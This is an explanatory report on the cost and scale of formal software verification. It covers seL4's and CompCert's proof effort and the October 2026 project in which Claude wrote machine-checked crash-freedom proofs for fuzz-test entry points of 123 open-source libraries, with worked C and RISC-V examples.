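# The cost and scale of formal software verification after Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

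## What formal verification is, and what was claimed in October 2026

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, for every input and state that the statement covers. The idea dates from the 1960s. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 1967 and 1969 for it, and contrasts verification with the usual ways of gaining confidence in software, which are testing, hunting for bugs and reviewing code. Verification gives stronger assurance because a proof rules out every bug that would violate the property, including bugs nobody has thought of. It has also been very expensive. Specialists spent years verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, probably the best-known verified program.

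Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how Claude, the AI company's language model, wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Theorem, a formal methods company, took part in the work. Whether the title is right depends on what those proofs establish and on which costs have fallen. A four-line function is enough to explain most of the terms needed to answer both questions.

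### A test and a proof

The function below, in the programming language C, looks up one entry in `a`, a table of ten whole numbers. `i` is the position the caller wants, counting from 0.

```c
int lookup(int a[10], int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= 10) return -1;
    return a[i];
}
```

The second line is a bounds check. C doesn't check bounds automatically, so without that line a call with `i` = 10 would read whatever is in memory just past the table. The program might crash or reveal part of a password to a stranger.

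A tester would call the function with a few positions, say 0, 5, 9, 10 and −1, and compare the answers with the right ones, which checks only those five calls. The position is a 32-bit number with 4,294,967,296 possible values, which a computer could try in seconds. But the table holds ten more 32-bit numbers that can also vary, so there are 2³⁵² different calls, a number of 106 digits and more than any computer could ever try.

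The proof takes two cases. Let `a` be any table of ten cells and `i` any 32-bit integer. If `i` is below 0 or above 9, the function returns −1 and never touches the table. Otherwise `i` is one of the numbers from 0 to 9, so `a[i]` is one of the ten cells. Every integer falls into one case or the other, and so:

> For every table `a` of ten cells and every 32-bit integer `i`, `lookup(a, i)` returns normally and reads no memory outside `a`.

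This is all that "for every input" means. The argument uses only facts that hold for all the values of `i` in a case at once, instead of checking each value, so two cases can replace 2³⁵² tests.

Suppose the programmer had typed `i > 10` instead of `i >= 10`. A test generator that picks positions at random would hit the one bad value about once in four billion tries, though a careful human tester would try 10 on purpose. The proof would fail immediately. The second case would now show only that `i` is at most 10, which doesn't imply that it is at most 9, and the programmer could find the bug from the step that failed.

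The theorem also has the condition that the table must have ten cells. If another part of the program passes in a table of five, the theorem does not apply to that call, even if the proof is sound. Theorems about real programs have many more such conditions.

### What checks the proof, and what nothing checks

The indented sentence above is a specification, the exact statement of what is to be proved about a program. A proof with two cases fits in a paragraph, but a proof about a real program needs thousands, and people make mistakes over that many. People who verify software therefore write their proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, in which the user defines the program, states the property and builds the proof step by step. When a step fails, Rocq displays what remains to be shown. For the mistyped `lookup`, it would display the goal that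 `i` is at most 9, next to the known fact that `i` is at most 10. Fang (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, attributes an AI agent's success with Rocq to this display, and reports that the same set-up failed to complete verification with Dafny, a language whose tools search for proofs automatically.

A proof assistant uses a deliberately small program, called the proof checker or kernel, to accept or reject each step of a proof. Much of the case for letting language models write proofs depends on this checker. A model may invent a step that does not follow, but Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Nobody has to trust the model or even read its proof. The checker could itself contain a mistake, so the developers of Lean (2026) host several kernels that different people wrote independently.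 If two kernels disagree, one of them has a bug.

No proof checker can establish that the specification was the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification.

The word "model" is needed because a compiler translates the C source code into a binary, the machine code that the processor runs, and may rearrange the program on the way. Given `lookup`, a good compiler will merge the two comparisons into one by reading `i` as an unsigned number, so that −1 becomes a very large positive number and fails the same check as 10. This change is correct, but compilers have bugs, and a proof about the C code carries over to the binary only if the compiler made no mistake.

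One solution is to prove the theorem about the binary directly. This requires a machine model, which is a mathematical description of how a processor and operating system execute a program, including what each instruction does to memory and what happens when the program requests more of it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, favors this approach because the compiler no longer has to be free of bugs and the method works for any programming language. However, the theorem holds for only one kind of processor. Anthropic's proofs concern RISC-V, an open processor design, and a proof about a RISC-V binary does not cover the x86 binary compiled from the same source. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model but far more common.

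The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. For a proof about a binary, it consists of the specification, the machine model and the checker. If the model returned zero for a forbidden memory access, where a real processor would stop the program, the checker would accept proofs that programs with such accesses never crash. So the size of the trusted base matters more to a reader than the size of the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues, a Google team that verified the code behind the Signal messenger, count about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to get right.

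### Crash freedom and functional correctness

The theorem about `lookup` shows crash freedom, which means that under the stated conditions the program never crashes, breaks memory safety or fails an assertion (a check that the programmer has placed in the code). It doesn't show that the answer is right. If the last line were changed to `return a[9 - i];`, the proof would still work, since 9 − `i` is also a number from 0 to 9, but the function would fetch the wrong cell for every valid position.

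Functional correctness is the stronger property that a program computes what its specification requires. The specification for `lookup` would be that the result equals `a[i]` when `i` is between 0 and 9, and −1 otherwise. The altered function does not meet this specification. The original does, but if the table contains −1, the caller cannot tell that stored value from the −1 returned for an out-of-range index. This fault is in the specification itself, so no proof that the function meets the specification will reveal it.

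Specifications for real programs can be just as short. For lean-zip, a compression program that its developers verified in Lean, kirancodes paraphrases a main theorem roughly this way: if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original back. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only files that the program's own compressor made, so it may not cover a damaged or malicious file from elsewhere.

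Crash freedom does not rule out a large class of errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks after the verification project, deals with software that breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect; for example, a payment program can charge the wrong customer without crashing.

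Crash freedom is a practical property to check because nobody needs to work out what the program is for. Fuzz testing has long relied on this: a fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for crashes, without checking whether the output is correct. Since a library does not run by itself, its developers write entry points, which are small test programs that each feed one input into the library. An entry point for `lookup` might use the first four bytes of the input as the position and the next forty as the table, then call `lookup`. The 123 libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs such tests on open-source software.

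A fuzzer's entry point is already close to a specification. Fuzzing shows that the program did not crash on the inputs tried, and the corresponding theorem is that it crashes on no input below a certain size. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 entry points into statements of this kind, with a 64 MB input limit. The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits.

### Where verification costs money

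A falling price for proofs is not the same as a falling price for verification, which has at least five costs.

1. Writing the specification. Somebody has to decide what the program should do and say so exactly. According to bliudze, this often takes as much expertise as the proof. A broken program can satisfy a specification that is too weak, and one that is too strong may rule out any efficient program.
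2. Modelling the machine. For `lookup` the model needs a handful of instructions. For a real binary it needs the processor's instructions and whatever the program asks of the operating system. The work is large, but one model can serve every program for the same machine.
3. Finding the proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that even experts find this slow and prone to error with a proof assistant. The firm, which does formal methods for a living, found Claude surprisingly good at it, though at that time a person still had to guide the model through the project.
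4. Running the checker. This costs computer time and no labour. It is negligible for two cases and need not be for millions of lines.
5. Redoing the proof when the code changes. If the table grows to twelve cells, the specification and both cases need revision. bliudze describes proofs as brittle, in that a small change to a program can force significant rework. Proofs about binaries have an extra weakness here, since a new version of the compiler can change the machine code while the source stays the same.

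Language models most obviously cut the cost of finding the proof. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has already moved to specification and modelling. Their employer, Runtime Verification, does this sort of work for clients and so has an interest in the answer, but their reasoning does not depend on that interest, because when one of several costs falls sharply, the others make up a larger share of the total. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by astrangeattractor, includes in its list of barriers that people may not adopt the verified code, which is separate from the cost of verification. This is less of a problem when working on existing libraries, as Anthropic did, than when writing verified replacements.

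### The claim and its coverage

Anthropic's post says that most software is full of bugs, that AI can now find and exploit them easily, and that defenders therefore need "ways to prove that code is free of bugs". It says formal verification could supply such proofs, but has until now taken experts years of work, which put it out of reach for most real projects. Anthropic claims to "show this is no longer the case". The summary line circulated with the post describes the result as proofs of "security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries", and adds that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

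"This" could refer to the years of expert effort or to the impracticality for most real-world projects. A single project can refute the old rule that verification takes years, and Anthropic says its own took a few weeks. Showing that verification is now practical for most real-world projects would take much broader evidence, because all 123 libraries came with fuzz tests that could serve as specifications, and plenty of software has no such tests. The title claims less than that. It compares the work with the past ("a much larger scale") without saying how much larger the scale is or at what price. The phrase "free of bugs", however, overstates what crash freedom guarantees.

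The trade press covered the story within a day. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, published on DevOps.com on 23 October, Smith (2026) wrote that verification had until then been "too expensive for almost everyone" and that the research "suggests that's changing", which fairly paraphrases Anthropic's title. The full headline makes a stronger claim, that Claude writes the proofs "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries".

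The theorems are about 239 entry points, roughly two per library, although that wording suggests that whole libraries were proved correct. Suppose that `lookup` belongs to a library with a second function, `store`, which writes to the table without a bounds check, and that the entry point never calls `store`. The theorem about the entry point is true and the checker accepts it, but an attacker can still use `store` to overwrite memory.

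A day later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stated in its headline what the proofs cover and gave most of the conditions in the article. The program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, provided it is a static binary (one file with all the code it needs) running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour. EconoTimes added that the guarantee "does not establish that the libraries have no other bugs".

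The Russian technology site OpenNET was similarly careful. Its article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code while the program runs) and misbehaving hardware as risks outside the proofs, although its first paragraph, too, refers to proofs for 123 libraries. Reports of the line count differ. OpenNET and Smith both give 180 million, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, links to Anthropic's post and writes of a billion lines of Rocq. Perhaps they are counting different things. Keles also says that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems described this way can still have bugs.

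EconoTimes reports that Claude patched bugs it found, and that the published material includes the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. Where a target did need a change, the theorem can only be about the patched code, so people who run the library benefit once they have installed the patch.

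## What verification cost when people wrote the proofs

The best-documented example of the work a large proof required is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In July 2009 its developers, a research group in Sydney, finished proving that its 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years of work, compared with just over two for writing the kernel.

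### seL4's twenty person-years

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each system call must achieve, an executable specification states how, and the C code does the work. Two proofs then connect the levels, by showing that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, divide the effort like this:

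| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Writing the kernel (a prototype in the language Haskell, then the C code) | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof connecting the abstract and executable specifications | 8 |
| Proof connecting the executable specification and the C code | 3 |

Specifying what the kernel should do took much less work than proving that it does so. The paper reports that 80% of the eight person-years went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every system call. One such invariant is that a reference to a thread really points to a thread. Proving the invariants took 6.4 person-years, more than half of the proof work specific to seL4.

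The nine person-years of work on tools would not need to be repeated, because the next project can reuse the tools. The team forecast that verifying another kernel by the same method would take six person-years, or eight including writing the kernel. This assumes people who already know the method. A standard formula for estimating software development effort gives four person-years for a kernel of this size with no proof.

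The paper puts the cost at $362 per line of code for the whole project and $127 per line for a repeat, which implies about $139,000 per person-year and a total of about $3.1 million. For comparison, it cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification that requires less proof than seL4 has. A footnote corrects the team's 2009 paper, which misprinted that figure as $10,000. With the misprint, seL4 would look almost thirty times cheaper than certification, rather than almost three times.

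The effort figures are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. The 20 person-years are a rough, conservative estimate. The 2014 paper stars the numbers that come from counting each contributor's work week by week, and this one has no star. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, gives about 25 person-years for everything from design to proof. It says the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, leaving out the code that starts the machine.

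The proof-to-code ratio, meaning lines of proof divided by lines of program, also depends on what is counted. Dividing 200,000 lines of proof by 8,700 lines of program gives the usual 23. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) attributes about 165,000 of the proof lines to the refinement proofs (the two that connect the levels), and counting only those gives 19. Dividing all 200,000 lines by the verified C alone gives 27.

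### A compiler, a file system and some smaller programs

CompCert, a verified C compiler, had a much lower ratio of proof to code, at just over five lines of proof per line of compiler. Its main theorem is that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source requires. Donaldson counts about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines describing the programming languages involved and 32,000 lines of proof. Obua, Fleuriot and colleagues (2014) record in *ProofPeer* that one to three people worked on it from 2005 to 2008. Leroy (2011) reports in *Verifying a compiler* that by 2011 it had reached 50,000 lines of Coq and taken four person-years.

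The difference comes partly from the programs themselves. Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, as functions that take in one version of a program and return another, so he could reason about them directly in Coq. seL4 is C code that changes shared memory through pointers, and its proof has to show at every step that a change in one place has not broken something elsewhere.

The projects differed much less in how many lines each person wrote per year. seL4's 200,000 lines took 20 person-years, or 10,000 lines per person-year, and CompCert's 50,000 took four, or 12,500 per person-year. Obua and colleagues also list a machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem, a result in pure mathematics, at 60,000 lines. One person wrote it between 2000 and 2005, which is about 12,000 lines a year if that person worked on little else. The counts mix definitions with proofs, so the agreement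 may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that seL4 took more work because it needed more proof for each line of code, not because its proof engineers were slower.

Choosing a better programming language can reduce the effort of verification. The seL4 team designed a restricted language called Cogent, whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the Cogent source. They used it to write a file system, BilbyFs, and proved two of its main operations correct. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports an effort of 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of Cogent, against 1.65 per 100 lines of C for seL4. That is 58% less, but the BilbyFs proof was unfinished, and lines of Cogent and C are not directly comparable. The paper claims a saving of a third to a half.

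The ratio can be lower still for small programs and more automated tools. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) found an average of 1.14 lines of specification and proof per line of ordinary code and tests in a set of Dafny exercises, ranging from 0.27 to 4.31. But Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering checks can make a working automated proof fail, and cites Amazon engineers whose verified authorization engine shipped late because such failures multiplied as the code grew.

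These cases are few and biased toward successful projects, since teams that gave up seldom publish how much effort each line took. Obua and colleagues' table of major proof efforts has only five rows, three of them for pure mathematics. The 2014 seL4 paper mentions a project that set out to verify Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V but ended by demonstrating its techniques on a small idealised hypervisor. It also mentions a 1970s attempt to verify a secure Unix, which finished a fifth of its implementation proofs in five person-years. Nearly everyone involved was a researcher, often building the tools while using them.

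The cost of proving crash freedom alone can't be determined from these projects either, because both seL4 and CompCert have proofs of much stronger properties. It would have been lower, but for seL4 the saving might have been modest, because a proof of crash freedom would also need many of the expensive invariants (objects in memory do not overlap, pointers lead to valid objects).

### Predicting the effort

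Companies had nothing on which to base a price for a proof, so Klein and colleagues looked for a basis in seL4's records.

Across seL4's system calls, the size of the specification rose in proportion to the size of the code, with a correlation of 0.95 between lines of executable specification and lines of C. Function points, which software firms use to size a program from its requirements, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the C code. The effort of a proof also rose in proportion to its length (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit), but a second way of measuring the relation gave a quite different number of lines per week.

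Klein and colleagues found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of its statement, measured by the number of distinct definitions the statement uses. A likely reason is that every operation has to preserve every invariant. Ten operations and ten invariants give 100 combinations to prove, and twenty of each give 400.

If proof effort grows with the square of program size, large programs are out of reach for human provers. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, so a program ten times as large would take a hundred times the effort, or 1,100 person-years. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that splitting a program of size *n* into *k* separate modules would reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*. Ten modules the size of seL4 would then take 110 person-years. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because specifying the modules separately makes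 the total specification longer, and a kernel as small as seL4 has few places where it can be split.

The calculation rests on a chain of correlations that nobody has tested as a whole. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured size differently in different correlations, and that the quadratic fit is much weaker when a statement's size includes definitions its proof never uses. The multiplier also varies widely between projects. They cite a wider study of about 200 proof developments in which the quadratic pattern held for only about 50, though software verification was well represented among the best fits. All of these measurements also come from finished specifications, whereas a real project rewrites its specification as it goes.

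Even halfway through a proof, a team has trouble estimating how much work is left. Brugger, Keusch and colleagues (2026), in *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects*, write that managers have no effective way to assess progress, since a successful run of a verification tool may depend on unproved assumptions or on a specification that constrains very little. They propose a measure that combines how much of the code the specifications constrain with how many assumptions the proofs still need. Donaldson describes the same problem from the perspective of someone writing the proof. A minor lemma turns out to need an extra condition, which must then be added to every theorem that depends on it.

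### Keeping a proof up to date

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, critics of the field whom Donaldson quotes, wrote that the "discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification". They objected that proofs were brittle. The seL4 team's experience, as reported in the 2014 paper, supports this objection for some changes but not others.

| Change to seL4 | Work to make it | Work to repair the proof |
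|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | A day | Under a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row is discouraging because the new permissions were created and destroyed in the middle of other operations. This broke invariants all over the kernel, and repairing them took 17% of the original proof effort. However, a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which take up much of the maintenance of ordinary software.

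Once the main proof existed, new properties took less work to prove. Proving that seL4 prevents unauthorized changes to data took 7.4 person-months, because the team could reason about the short abstract specification and use the earlier proof to extend the result to the C code. Proving that it prevents leaks took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of them spent reworking the specification and the old proofs. The team estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years. Extending the guarantee from the C code to the binary took about two person-years.

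The seL4 proof has kept growing. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, gives 480,000 lines for 2014. The title of Andronick's *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* (2019) gives a million, and Heiser now puts the total at well over a million, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. That is more than 80 lines of proof per line of code. This ratio should not be compared with the 23 of 2009 because, as Andronick explains, seL4 now has many proofs of different properties for different processors and configurations, rather than one proof.

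Each seL4 proof needs funding. In 2022 Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, had money to prove the invariants for 64-bit Arm processors and was seeking more for the refinement proofs and the work that follows them. The proof of functional correctness for those processors was completed in 2024, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced that the security proofs are complete too. Heiser notes that the verification still covers only one processor core at a time.

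In 2011 researchers calculated a guaranteed upper limit on how long the seL4 kernel can take to respond. According to *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026), nobody could reproduce that result by about 2017, because nobody maintained the analysis tool and there were no trustworthy timings for the processor. Sillitoe's team has had to re-establish the limit on a different processor.

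### Why most software went without proofs

Kleppmann explained in December 2025 that so few developers followed seL4's example because, for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proof that would remove them. Kleppmann put the proof at half a person-day per line of code. This matches seL4, where the proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. At 220 working days a year, that is 4,400 person-days, or 0.51 per line.

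At the 2014 paper's rate of pay, half a day per line costs about $320. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of finished software. A proof at seL4's price therefore costs between $107,000 and $320,000 for each bug it removes, and it is worth the money only if the average bug would have done more damage than that. A bug in a helicopter's flight computer might, but most bugs in most programs do far less. The proof also did some of the work of ordinary testing by finding 144 defects in seL4's C code, where earlier use had found 16. Divided among those 144 defects, the proof's cost comes to about $19,000 each, though other methods would have found many of them for less.

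The estimate of half a day per line includes the nine person-years spent on reusable tools. Without that work, each line took a little over two hours, and the team's forecast for a second kernel works out to just over one hour per line. At that rate, the threshold would fall to between $32,000 and $96,000 per bug, which is still too high for most programs.

Kleppmann also argues that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so a company that weighs only its own losses will pay for less verification than would be worthwhile if users' losses were counted too. Kleppmann's self-described wild guess is that only a few hundred people in the world can write the proofs. At half a day per line, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years, or a year's work for a large share of those people.

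For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who do verification for a living and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten participants raised costs and benefits as a barrier, one of them calling verification "ridiculously expensive", and 22 named the criticality of the software as a main reason for using verification. More than half of the 30 develop tools that they use themselves, so they had reason to play down the cost.

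seL4 itself passes the test because so many systems can share one proof. Its designers kept the kernel general so that it could serve in many products without new proofs, and it now runs in electric cars and in autonomous aircraft. Heiser writes that only such a highly reusable piece of software can justify the effort.

Kleppmann expected AI to change this balance by making proofs far cheaper, and thought that the spread of AI-written code would also increase demand for them. But cost was never the only obstacle. Donaldson, who left formal methods for fuzzing after a decade of trying to make them scale, also blames the work of building tools for real programming languages, which are irregular, and the difficulty of dividing a proof among a team. Eleven of the 29 interviewees said that verification works only where the requirements are clear, which cheaper proofs will not change. Some thought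 it suited stable, self-contained code that many people use, such as a library, better than most programs.

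## What Claude proved about the 123 libraries, and how

Some of those interviewees thought that libraries suit verification well, and any library in OSS-Fuzz already has the clear requirement that its entry points should never crash. Anthropic and Theorem built on that requirement. According to EconoTimes, they restated the expected outcome of each fuzz test as a property of a compiled program, Claude wrote a proof of that property, and Rocq's kernel checked the proof. When a bug in a library made the property false, Claude patched the library and wrote a proof for the patched version.

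### From a fuzz test to a binary

OSS-Fuzz entry points in C have a standard form. In that form, the one sketched earlier for `lookup` looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    int i, a[10];
    if (size < 44) return 0;
    memcpy(&i, data, 4);
    memcpy(a, data + 4, 40);
    lookup(a, i);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer supplies `data`, a block of bytes, and `size`, its length. The function stops if `size` is less than 44, because the position and the table together take up 44 bytes.

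Turning such a test into a specification takes little extra work, because whoever wrote it already had to work out how to prepare the arguments, which functions to call and in what order. A fuzzer that misuses a library reports crashes that aren't real bugs.

The theorem's strength depends on the assertions in the test. Suppose an entry point compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output equals the original. A failed assertion counts as a crash, so the theorem implies that decompression recovers the original for every input below the size limit. This is a functional correctness property, close to lean-zip's main theorem.

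A fuzzer calls the entry point over and over in one long-running process. The theorem is about a process that starts, handles one input and exits, so the entry point needs a short main function around it to read the input and pass it on. A compiler then turns the test, the library and the parts of the C library they use into one RISC-V binary. OpenNET gives about 18,000 instructions as the size of one such binary. `lookup` alone compiles to eight:

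```
lookup: li   t0, 9          # t0 = 9
        bltu t0, a1, bad    # if i > 9 (unsigned), go to bad
        slli a1, a1, 2      # a1 = 4 * i
        add  a0, a0, a1     # a0 = address of a[i]
        lw   a0, 0(a0)      # load the 4 bytes stored there
        ret
bad:    li   a0, -1
        ret
```

`a0`, `a1` and `t0` are registers, storage cells inside the processor. When the function starts, `a0` holds the address of the table and `a1` holds `i`.

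A proof about these instructions takes the compiler out of the trusted base and also avoids reasoning about C, whose standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. A compiler may handle such an operation in any way, and a mathematical description of C has to allow for that, whereas a RISC-V addition always gives the same result. Leip gives the smaller model as a reason for working on binaries, and adds that the method also covers machine code that people have optimised by hand. For OpenNET, the main advantage is that existing code can stay as it is, while the seL4 team's Cogent required developers to write their programs in a new language.

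The drawback is that a binary doesn't keep the arrays, types or variable names of its source code. The proof must show from addresses and registers that, for example, forty particular bytes are a table of ten numbers.

### The theorem and its conditions

In words, the theorem about a binary is that it exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. To put this in notation, let a *state* be the contents of the registers and memory at one moment, together with what the modelled Linux records about the process. Let start(*B*, *m*, *x*) be the state in which the binary *B* begins, with *m* bytes of memory and the input *x*. Let step(*s*) be the state that follows *s* after one instruction. Then:

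> For every input *x* with |*x*| < 64 MB, there is a number *n* such that stepⁿ(start(*B*, *m*, *x*)) is a normal exit.

Here |*x*| is the length of *x*, and stepⁿ means taking *n* steps. A crash or a failed assertion ends the run in a state other than a normal exit, so a run that exits normally contains neither.

The phrase "there is a number *n*" also requires the program to finish. A weaker theorem, requiring only that no step leads to a crash, would hold even for a program stuck in an endless loop. EconoTimes wrote that the programs "would exit normally", which implies the stronger version.

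Each condition has a job in the statement.

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Input under 64 MB | Limits *x*. With no limit at all, a program that counts bytes in a 32-bit number could overflow at 4 GB, and the theorem would be false for many otherwise sound programs. |
| Single thread | Gives every state only one next instruction. Two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof would have to cover all of them. |
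| Static linking | Puts all the code into *B*. A dynamically linked program runs whichever version of a shared library the computer has. |
| Fixed memory | Sets *m*, which determines when a request for more memory fails. |
| Modelled Linux process on RISC-V | Defines "start" and "step", including what the program gets back when it asks Linux for something. |

Memory safety needs more care than crashes do, because a processor keeps no record of where one C array ends and the next begins. A program that reads the eleventh element of a ten-element array usually gets some number back and continues, and it may well exit normally. Fuzz tests therefore add a check before each memory access that stops the program if the access is out of bounds. For a theorem about a binary to cover these errors, either the binary must contain the same checks, which turn a memory error into an ordinary crash, or the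 model must track which memory the program may use for what. A theorem with neither would miss small overruns, which are among the bugs that attackers exploit. The published specifications, not the press reports, define what "memory-safety error" means in these theorems.

### Following the instructions

Section 1's proof about `lookup` took two cases. The proof about the binary has the same two, but it has to follow every instruction.

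After the first instruction, `t0` is 9. The second compares `t0` with `i`, which splits the proof into two cases. If the program jumps to `bad`, it loads −1 and returns without accessing the table. If it doesn't jump, `i` is between 0 and 9. The shift then makes `a1` equal to 4*i*, which is at most 36, and the addition gives *a* + 4*i*, where *a* is the table's address. The load reads the four bytes from *a* + 4*i* to *a* + 4*i* + 3. The last of these is at most *a* + 39, and the table occupies the bytes from *a* to *a* + 39, so the program reads only the table.

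A complete proof also needs facts that nobody would mention when reasoning about the C code. For instance, the table must not run past the highest address in memory, and the place where the program stored its return address must still hold that address when the function ends. The proof must show that such facts still hold after every instruction that writes to memory.

This helps explain why the proofs are so long. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The 180 million lines average about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points, so some of the proofs must be much longer than that one.

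### A bug that only a long input can reach

`lookup` has no loops, but real libraries have many. According to *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО* (2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, one bug Claude found was a counter underflow in decompression code that could make a program write outside its permitted memory. The following invented code has the same kind of bug. It fills a table of 16,777,216 cells from compressed input, in which the byte 255 stands for two zeros and every other byte stands for itself.

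```c
uint32_t left = 16777216;            /* free cells in the table */
while (left != 0 && (c = next_byte()) != END) {
    if (c == 255) { *out++ = 0; *out++ = 0; left -= 2; }
    else          { *out++ = c;             left -= 1; }
}
```

Suppose a 255 arrives when only one cell is free. The program writes two zeros, the second past the end of the table, and subtracts 2 from `left`, which is 1. An unsigned number can't be negative, so `left` wraps round to 4,294,967,295. The loop, which should have stopped at 0, continues as long as there is input, so an attacker who chose that input can overwrite memory beyond the table.

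No input shorter than about 8.4 MB can trigger this bug, because the table has to be almost full first. But about one in 257 inputs of 17 MB of random bytes would trigger it, because the counter passes through 1 in nearly every run, and the next byte is 255 one time in 256.

A fuzzer is unlikely to try inputs of that size. Most C fuzzers are guided by coverage: they keep an input and build on it if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. Here a two-byte input already runs every line. No new code runs while the counter falls from 16 million to 1, so the fuzzer does not build on longer inputs. Long inputs are also slow to test. If the program handles 100 MB a second, it can run about six 17 MB inputs in the time it takes to run many thousands of short ones.

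A proof doesn't need a long input. It needs an invariant, here that exactly `left` cells are free from `out` onwards. The invariant is true at the start. The proof then has to show that one pass through the loop, beginning in *any* state where the invariant holds, does no harm and leaves the invariant true. By induction, the same then holds for any number of passes. (The loop also has to end, and it does, because every pass uses up one byte of a finite input.)

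The program needs one free cell for an ordinary byte and two for a 255, but the loop condition guarantees only that `left` is at least 1. The proof therefore stops at the 255 case, where it must show 2 ≤ `left` but only 1 ≤ `left` is known. The table's size doesn't affect this.

A proof can also get stuck when the program is correct. An earlier part of the program might reject any input in which a 255 could arrive at the wrong moment, but the invariant leaves this fact out. So each time a proof gets stuck, Claude has to work out whether the missing fact is true. If it is, the invariant needs strengthening. If it isn't, the code needs a patch, which in this example is a check that `left` is at least 2 before the program writes two zeros.

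Crash freedom constrains the patch very little. A decompressor that rejects every input never crashes, and Rocq would accept a proof of that as readily as a proof about a careful repair. *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО* says that automatic patching and re-proving spare developers from checking every line by hand. That is reasonable for the lines of proof, but for the patches it is reasonable only if the library's other tests are good enough to show that it still works.

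### The bugs Claude found

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132, so outsiders can check it more easily than the total.

The other bugs described in *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО* also suggest why years of fuzzing had missed them. Revealing a bug in an image decoder took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. libFuzzer, whose entry-point format the example above uses, stops any run that takes more than 2 GB unless the user raises the limit, so at its default settings it would have stopped before reaching the bug. An out-of-bounds read depended on the order in which a program performed operations on open files, and a test that always performs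 them in the same order can't reach such a bug, whatever the input.

The image decoder also shows how a theorem's conditions determine which bugs a proof attempt can expose. The theorem about the faulty decoder could have been true if inputs had been limited to 32 MB. It could also have been true with a memory limit of 1 GB, because the program might have run out of memory before it reached the fault.

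Another bug on the list let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. This is a logic bug, so unless an assertion covered it, Claude probably noticed it while studying the code for the proof.

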